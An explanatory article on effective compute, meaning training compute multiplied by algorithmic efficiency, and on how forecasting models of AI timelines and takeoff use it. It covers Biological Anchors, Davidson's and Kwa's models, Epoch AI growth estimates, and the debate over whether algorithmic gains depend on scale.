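# Effective compute in models of automated AI research and takeoff

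## What effective compute is and where it enters a takeoff model

Effective compute is a measure of the resources behind an AI model: the amount of computation that went into training it, multiplied by how efficiently the training algorithms used that computation. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI systems will be able to do AI research in place of people, and how fast AI would improve after that. The period from automated coding or research to AI far beyond human ability goes by the name of takeoff. Part of the process has already begun. At AI companies, models rather than people now produce most of the code, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

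Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, its parameters, until its outputs improve. Every adjustment costs arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten. This count is the training compute, C. Software efficiency, S, is how many times less training compute developers need to reach a fixed capability than they needed in a chosen base year. It equals 1 in the base year by definition. Effective compute, E, is the product:

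E = C × S

"Software" here covers everything except the chips, including algorithms, data, code and training methods. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The unit of E is therefore the base-year FLOP. If a model has an effective compute of 10²⁷ with 2020 as the base, someone restricted to 2020 methods would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to match it, though this is usually untested.

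The Astral Codex Ten article also gives growth rates from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, training compute grows about 3.6-fold and algorithms get about 3 times more efficient. Suppose the largest training run in the base year uses 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, C is 3.6 × 10²⁵ and S is 3, so E is 1.08 × 10²⁶, or 10.8 times its base-year value (the article gives 10.7 because of rounding). That is roughly one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. After two years, E has grown about 117-fold.

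Growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency are easier to combine on a logarithmic scale than as percentages. Growth of 260% in compute and 200% in efficiency makes 980% together. In orders of magnitude, the same growth is 0.56 from compute plus 0.48 from algorithms, or about 1.03, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Davidson splits the compute part again, into dollars spent on the largest training run and FLOP per dollar, and adds three growth rates instead of two. A forecaster can then estimate each from its own data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) converts 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible software gains directly into 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress, on the grounds that effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year.

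### Equal capability

C can in principle be counted, while S is a comparison whose value depends on what "the same capability" means. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a model could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, which is a gain of about 1.7 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the skill of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. It puts the fall in the training needed to reach that level at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Some of the difference between the two rates may reflect the choice of capability as much as any change in the pace of research.

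"Efficiency" can also refer to other quantities, such as the price of a fixed level of performance. That price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). These prices are a poor guide to S because they also reflect cheaper hardware, commercial pricing and the practice of spending more on training so that a model costs less to run.

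A harder problem is that S describes the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) illustrates this with a benchmark on which the compute needed to score 50% could fall every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%. Forecasters need S for capabilities that no model yet has, and they generally assume that gains measured on old tasks carry over. Some researchers dispute this assumption, as well as the idea that one number can represent both chips and algorithms.

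Modellers treat capability as distinct from E but rising with it, so a tenfold gain in E counts the same whether it came from chips or algorithms. How much capability that gain adds is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues use a relationship from Epoch AI's data that implies about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests roughly one standard deviation of human performance in programming and mathematics contests, "with big error bars".

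### From brain comparisons to Biological Anchors

The idea of a compute threshold for human-level AI is older than any estimate of S. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers' operations per second with the human brain's and predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same reasoning and each predicted the late 2020s. This history comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose members think the early predictions have held up surprisingly well. But comparing speeds accounts only for the compute needed to run a mind, not for the compute needed to train one or the possibility that researchers will find ways to train one with less.

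Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put both in. Her draft report of 2020, known as Biological Anchors, asks how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, using the methods of 2020. For the part she weighted most heavily, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

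Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs to do as much thinking as a person does in one second (a "subjective second"). Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ if future networks have a ratio of computation to size similar to that of present ones. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, with K and α taken from experiments on smaller networks. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model has to act before it learns whether it acted well. H multiplies everything else, and Cotra thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so her median requirement runs from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones.

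Three more anchors are based on other biological quantities: the computation a brain performs over a human childhood, the amount of information in the genome, and the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

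Algorithmic progress then lowers the requirement year by year. Cotra started from the AlexNet result, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, and assumed slower progress, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that nobody has yet trained a model to do. If the 2020 requirement is T and progress has since reduced it to T/S, developers can afford the training run once their compute C satisfies C ≥ T/S. This is equivalent to C × S ≥ T, where C × S is effective compute. Most later modellers describe effective compute as rising towards a fixed requirement, rather than the requirement as falling.

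Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten article. That median now looks much too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. Her calculation also didn't account for AI systems contributing to AI research. Davidson included that contribution and assumed higher spending on training. Together, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043 with the same distribution of training requirements.

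### Three uses of compute

A model of automated AI research has to account for all three main uses of a company's chips, not just the largest training run. Training compute goes into the final AI model and, together with S, determines how capable it is. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas. Inference compute runs finished AI models, and when they work as coders or researchers, it determines how many can run at once and how fast they run.

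Final training runs often use only a small part of a company's research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of this compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. They found no public data on the share companies use to run AI for research, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that a leading company would come to use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate synthetic training data.

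Better software also reduces the compute needed to run a model, because an algorithm that reaches a given capability with less training often does so with a smaller model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that inference efficiency improves around 10 times a year and that inference compute grows 2.5 times or more. Together, these would let a company run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability each year. It could instead run fewer, smarter ones, which is probably worth more. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once models reach expert level at today's running costs. However, Davidson counts the compute for experiments in ordinary FLOP, so a shortage of chips can hold research back however many AI workers are available.

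### The feedback loop

These models share a four-step loop. More chips and better software raise effective compute. Higher effective compute raises the automated share, f, which is the fraction of coding or research tasks that AI can do in place of people. Automation raises research effort, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. More research effort raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute again.

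Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the loop down about as compactly as anyone has, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In slightly rearranged form:

f = σ(v × (log E − log E_half))

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

growth rate of S = R / S^β

In the first line, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as E rises. In the second, R is research effort and L is the number of human researchers. Dividing L by 1 − f reflects researchers concentrating on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute each contribute. In the third, β represents diminishing returns, meaning that the higher S is, the more effort the next gain takes. Kwa uses one series, C, for both training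 and experiments, and assumes that AI labour is never the scarce input.

If AI can do 40% of research tasks, v is 0.4, α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, all within Kwa's ranges, a tenfold rise in E lifts the automated share to about 63%. Human researchers then cover 37% of the tasks instead of 60%, so each remaining task gets 1.6 times as much labour. Because the exponent on labour, α, is small, this raises research effort by only about 10%. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6 times a year in the near term, which by itself nearly doubles research effort each year. At this stage, most of the increase in research effort therefore comes from buying more chips, and the feedback from automation adds a modest amount.

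Whether the loop's effect stays modest depends on every link. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. They multiply the elasticities around the loop, so halving any one of them halves the loop's strength. Chan and colleagues list four frictions, each of which can be assigned to a link. Tasks that resist automation weaken the step from automation to effort, as do limits on experiment compute and data. Diminishing returns weaken the step from effort to software. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, delay the step from better software to a better model.

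Modellers disagree about what to include in the feedback loop. Davidson includes hardware research, and also lets AI raise economic output, which increases the money available for chips. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) also includes both hardware and software research. Kwa and the AI Futures Project take the supply of compute as given and model feedback only through software. Chan and colleagues also concentrate on software, since a better algorithm can be used almost immediately, while factories need time to produce better chips.

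### Timelines and takeoff

A threshold level of effective compute, E, divides the forecast into a timeline and a takeoff. The timeline is the date when E crosses the threshold, and takeoff is what follows. If the threshold is three orders of magnitude away and E grows by one order of magnitude a year, E crosses it in three years, and misplacing the threshold by one order of magnitude shifts the date by one year. Today's growth rate is a poor guide to takeoff, because by then AI is doing much of the work that determines the rate. Timeline forecasts can at least extrapolate past trends, whereas nobody has yet observed a takeoff.

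The AI Futures Project divides its model into three stages and uses the same equations throughout. The first stage ends with an automated coder, AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary as well. The third continues towards superintelligence. Kwa offers his model only for forecasting timelines. It has no separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. He thinks that if AI becomes superhuman at this skill, takeoff could be faster than his equations imply.

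Models also differ on when takeoff starts. Davidson measures it from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them, so his takeoff includes a period that the AI Futures Project counts as part of the timeline before takeoff. A "three-year takeoff" therefore means different things in the two frameworks.

In both frameworks, short timelines tend to go with fast takeoffs. Davidson argues that if full automation needs little effective compute, the distance from partial to full automation must also be small. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is not convinced, even though his own model has this property. He points out that if the threshold is reached late, a vast amount of compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to cross it may be very inefficient, which would leave a lot of room for fast improvement.

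## How fast hardware and algorithms have raised effective compute

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Software efficiency is much harder to measure, and recent estimates of its growth range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

### Spending, chips and training time

The compute in a training run depends on how much the company spends on chips, how many operations each dollar buys and how long the run lasts. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated 5 November), is that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The 90% interval is 4-fold to 6-fold.

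The same dashboard puts growth in the cost of training at 3.5 times a year. Operations per dollar have grown 1.49 times a year, according to Epoch AI's data on chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4 times a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5, as Epoch AI found from 38 models. Multiplying the three gives 7.3, which is too high. Length counts twice in that product, because a longer run also costs more. Dividing the growth in cost by the growth in length leaves 2.5 times a year for spending per day of training, and the split then comes out about right:

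2.5 (spending per day) × 1.49 (operations per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) ≈ 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, spending per day contributes a little over half of the growth. The three trends cover different periods, so the close match with the measured total is partly luck. An alternative split by Epoch AI covers models since 2018 and leaves out spending. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the speed of each chip 1.41 times and training time 1.53 times, while total training compute grew about 4.2 times.

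The figure for operations per dollar is an average over a period of uneven growth. Growth was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Operations per dollar then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Epoch AI also uses peak performance from the makers' specifications, which is higher than what companies get in practice.

Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. Let L be the length of the run in years, and g the combined growth rate of chips and algorithms. The effective compute of a run that has to end on a fixed date is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35,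 or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 months. Its central estimate for when runs will reach this limit is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow by a factor of only 3 to 4 a year, unless companies added chips faster. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the best length is under five months and runs reach the limit sooner.

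Compute spending shows no sign of slowing yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 a year at OpenAI. These totals cover much more than the largest training runs. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

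The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. This is slower than the growth in the compute that the largest runs use per day, which is about 3.7 times a year (2.5 × 1.49). If both trends continue, the largest runs will need a rising share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6 times a year, which is closer to the growth in chip supply than to that of the largest runs.

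### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how the training compute needed to reach it falls over time. If the least compute used to train a model to that level was C₁ FLOP at first and C₂ FLOP T years later, software efficiency grew by a factor of (C₁/C₂)^(1/T) a year. Many papers instead give a halving time, the number of months h in which the compute requirement halves. This corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so efficiency doubles each year if the halving time is 12 months and quadruples if it is 6 months.

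The AlexNet result comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Hernandez and Brown. AlexNet labels photographs from the ImageNet collection, and the correct label was among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took later image classifiers, mostly from public code, and calculated the training compute each needed to match that score by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and a version of ShuffleNet needed 25 times less. EfficientNet, in 2019, needed 44 times less, which corresponds to the required compute halving every 16 months.

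Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval, and small choices affect their estimate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Rates also differed between tasks. In machine translation, the transformer, the design behind present language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of 6 months. In Go, one research group reduced the compute needed eightfold in about a year.

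They thought their main figure probably underestimated progress at the frontier, because it starts from AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own savings over earlier methods, which could have needed far more compute to reach the same accuracy. They still used their efficiency results to make an early estimate of effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

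For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied on statistics instead of retraining. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores on three standard collections of text. The score is a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. They then fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^a + B / (D × e^(dt))^b

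N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since the base year. A larger model or more text lowers the loss, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly it falls. The terms e^(nt) and e^(dt) represent algorithmic progress, which makes a parameter or a word of text count for more in a later year than in the base year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software efficiency grows at the rate n + d.

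Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and picked one that did well at predicting models they had left out of the fit. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year (1.8 to 6.3). Forecasters usually round the yearly gain to 3. The trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for 6 of the roughly 10.3 orders of magnitude by which effective compute rose.

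No comparison in the data shows a saving of even 10,000 times, which is one reason to doubt the 22,000. Developers also adopted better algorithms and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In addition, the equation treats all developers as having equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher in this area, argued that this could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as 9 times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026. With updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3 times a year, but the 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 64.

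### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Language-model loss is a narrow measure of capability, and individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that capability equals k × ln C + b, where C is compute, k is the gain in capability per unit increase in ln C, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better algorithms and data, developers would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year to make the same gain.

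The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, in three families of Meta's Llama series. The original Llama models imply algorithmic progress of 5 times a year, Llama 2 implies 4 and Llama 3.1 implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

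The same k gives a growth rate for total effective compute. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year on their scale, so effective compute grew by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year. Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 15 index points for each tenfold gain in effective compute, gives a much lower rate. The index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, which would be 0.93 orders of magnitude, or less than ninefold, a year. The main disagreement is over how much capability to credit to extra compute, and the available data don't settle it.

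Other methods widen the range of estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets a low figure from prices. It estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Restricting the data to open models, to control for competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about 3 a year. This factor measures gains in the efficiency of running models, so it is evidence about S only if training efficiency has improved at a similar rate.

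Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, got the highest estimate. For each of several capability levels, Scher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a weighted average of 60× a year and a median of 16×. Lines fitted to so few points can be very inaccurate. Ho's essay gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, with similar performance and about 5 times less training compute. Taken literally, that is progress of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year.

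A comparison of two OpenAI models supports a more moderate rate. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this, Ho estimates a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

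Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says it changes from day to day. It is higher than the older figure partly because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, which his 2024 paper left out. The first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But hardly any public data exist on how much compute companies use for post-training, so nobody can fit a reliable trend to it. Kwa's model at METR assumes 5 times a year. A forecaster could defend any of 3, 5 or 10, but the case for 3 has weakened because that estimate covers only one stage of training and its data end in 2023.

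### The error in Biological Anchors

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 gave about 10.7, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also Epoch AI's figure in that comparison for physical compute alone.) They had algorithms improving by 30% a year, against a measured 200%. The two growth rates therefore break down as follows:

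- expected: 2.8 (compute) × 1.3 (algorithms) ≈ 3.6
- measured: 3.6 (compute) × 3.0 (algorithms) ≈ 10.7

The shortfall was 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms account for 0.36 of that, or about three quarters. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the growing length of training runs, which is roughly enough to explain the rest. Epoch AI's current figure for growth in training compute, 5 times a year, makes the compute forecasts look worse and lowers algorithms' share of the shortfall to about 60%.

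Cotra started from the AlexNet result, which measured progress on a task that by 2019 was easy and no longer interested anyone at the frontier. Researchers designed their models for the best final accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown noted that only AlexNet itself had been heavily tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. The Astral Codex Ten article attributes the slow rate to a lack of easy improvements left to find on such a task, whereas frontier AI still had plenty. It adds that measured rates can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some algorithmic gains are larger in larger training runs, so scale may also explain part of the difference.

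Difficulty can't be the full explanation. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target on the same images, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50, and found almost the same halving time, 17 months. The gap between images and language was far larger. Their paper already included a halving time of 6 months for translation. If Cotra had used that figure, her estimate would have been that algorithms improve about fourfold a year and effective compute grows about elevenfold, very close to what happened. This is easy to see in hindsight, but in 2020 the translation figure covered only three years and depended on a single invention, the transformer.

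Cotra then slowed her estimate of algorithmic progress further, from a halving time of 16 months (growth of 1.7 times a year) to one of about 32 months (30% a year). She did so because there was no transformative model to optimise directly, and because a second source suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. This adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error in her estimate for algorithms, and the choice of task accounts for the other two thirds.

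She also warned that, of her model's four main components, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". But the model used a single value for it, so her uncertainty did not widen the forecast. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this choice and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed.

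### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which then gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI, according to the Astral Codex Ten article. That result also depended on a second change Crox made. The new growth rates alone moved the online model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

The second change lowered the threshold for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and then applied the distance that Davidson assumes between partial and full automation. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios, two of which had growth slowing as training runs became too expensive. The three scenarios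 gave dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, which average to 2030. So the new growth rates account for roughly half of the shift from 2040, and the rest comes from a much more debatable judgement about what AI could already do.

Crox compared measured growth in effective compute of about 12 times a year with expected growth of about 2.5 times in the original, while the article compares 10.7 with 3.6. The two comparisons use similar rates for algorithms but different rates for physical compute. For measured growth, both use 3 times a year for algorithms, but Crox combined it with compute growth of about 4 times, and the article uses 3.6. Crox's expected rate of 2.5 comes from the settings of Davidson's online model, in which the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it that goes to chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips that goes to training grows 55%. Together these multiply compute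 by 1.9 a year. Slow improvement in the chips raises this to about 2, and algorithms add a factor of about 1.2. The article's expected rate of 3.6 combines a factor of 1.3 for algorithms with 2.8 for compute.

### Crossing four orders of magnitude

Davidson's central estimate is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of them. At a constant growth rate, the number of years needed to gain that much is 4 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

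| Source of the rates | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years for four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's online model | 2.0× | 1.2× | 2.5× | 10.1 |
| Cotra and Davidson, in the Astral Codex Ten article | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 7.2 |
| Epoch AI's data, in the same article | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 3.9 |
| Crox | 4× | 3× | 12× | 3.7 |
| Kwa | 2.6× | 5× | 13× | 3.6 |
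| Epoch AI's current compute trend with Ho's best guess | 5× | 10× | 50× | 2.4 |

Raising the annual growth factor from 3.6 to 10.7 saves more than three years. Raising it from 10.7 to 50 saves only another year and a half, though the increase is larger in both absolute and proportional terms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress gives a range of 1.7 to 4.0 years.

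The growth rate in the last row may be too high. It combines a compute trend that began in 2020 with a guess about recent software progress, and Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute stopped growing, a tenfold annual gain from algorithms would take four years to raise effective compute 10,000-fold.

All of these times assume that the distance stays at four orders of magnitude whatever the growth rate. That is reasonable if the threshold is based on something independent of past AI progress, such as the brain. If a forecaster instead estimates the distance from how much past gains in effective compute improved AI capabilities, a higher estimate of software progress also makes the distance longer, because the same past improvement corresponds to more orders of magnitude. Much of the apparent reduction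 in time then disappears.

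## Whether one number can stand for both hardware and algorithms

The number of years in the last table depends on adding orders of magnitude from chips to orders of magnitude from software. That works only if a better algorithm is equivalent to the same factor of extra compute at every scale and for every task. For example, a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model would have to halve it for a large one too, and reduce it by the same factor for writing code as for answering biology questions.

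On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, better software would then shift the whole line to the left without changing its slope. Suppose again that capability equals k × ln C + b. An old method has the values k₀ and b₀, and a new one has k₁ and b₁. To match the new method trained with compute C, the old method needs C multiplied by

gain = e^((b₁ − b₀)/k₀) × C^(k₁/k₀ − 1)

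If the slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is a constant, which can serve as S. If the new method has a steeper slope, the gain grows with compute and S has no single value. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed equal slopes because they had too little data to test whether the slopes differ. They measured slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 in three families of Llama models.

### Gains that grow with scale

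Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tries to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2023. They trained small transformers with old and new methods, varying one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

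Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, the usual earlier design, to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains did not simply multiply even at a single scale. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

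They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 gave nearly parallel lines, but the line for LSTMs was shallower. To reach a fairly poor loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got:

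352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Advice from 2020 favoured larger models. In 2022, research on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, and that the loss from following the older advice grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that developers had followed the older advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they had. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose value depends on compute make up 88% of the total.

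In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude. The paper's first version, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930, about twice the present figure, which suggests how sensitive the estimate is. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But the two changes kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way. Cunningham and colleagues regard the constant-gain model as conclusively refuted. That seems right for the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the gap nearly quadrupled, but the size of the gap at the frontier is much less certain.

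### What scale dependence does to a forecast

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of current transformers over LSTMs would grow 63% a year just because the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage of the same transformers over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of 2. A forecaster who chose a base year when LSTMs were standard would therefore see S rise even in years when nobody invented anything.

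Treating S as independent of C causes little error while compute keeps growing on trend, because the forecaster extrapolates the same mix of causes that produced the past figures. The forecast becomes less accurate when compute and software grow at different rates from before. Suppose S has grown 3-fold a year, and a factor of 1.63 of that came from the growth in compute. If compute stops growing, S will grow only 1.84-fold a year (3 / 1.63). Gaining four orders of magnitude would then take 15 years, while a forecaster who assumed independence would have expected 8. The same error affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while the hardware stays fixed.

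Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, which in the notation used here is:

capability = min(S, C) × C

If C is 1,000, better algorithms raise capability until S also reaches 1,000 and capability reaches a million. After that, better algorithms don't help until the developer has more compute. The real limit may be less strict. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. If the supply were fixed, human or AI researchers could look for methods that make the best use of it, as academic groups already do to some extent.

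Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, though still possible. Scale dependence also makes research harder, because a method that helps only in large runs can look unpromising in a small test, and a company short of compute for experiments might discard it.

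### Data, and what an older method could never do

S includes data by definition, so effective compute can still account for gains from better data, but those gains affect the explanation of why S grows. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms, because much of what they call algorithmic progress is really better data. He based this on experience and offered no detailed evidence.

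In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of only about 15 (1.57 a year for six years), so multiplying the separate gains, which gives 44, again overstates the total.

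The result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think the main achievement of design work was making large training runs possible, since older designs become unstable or far too slow as they grow.

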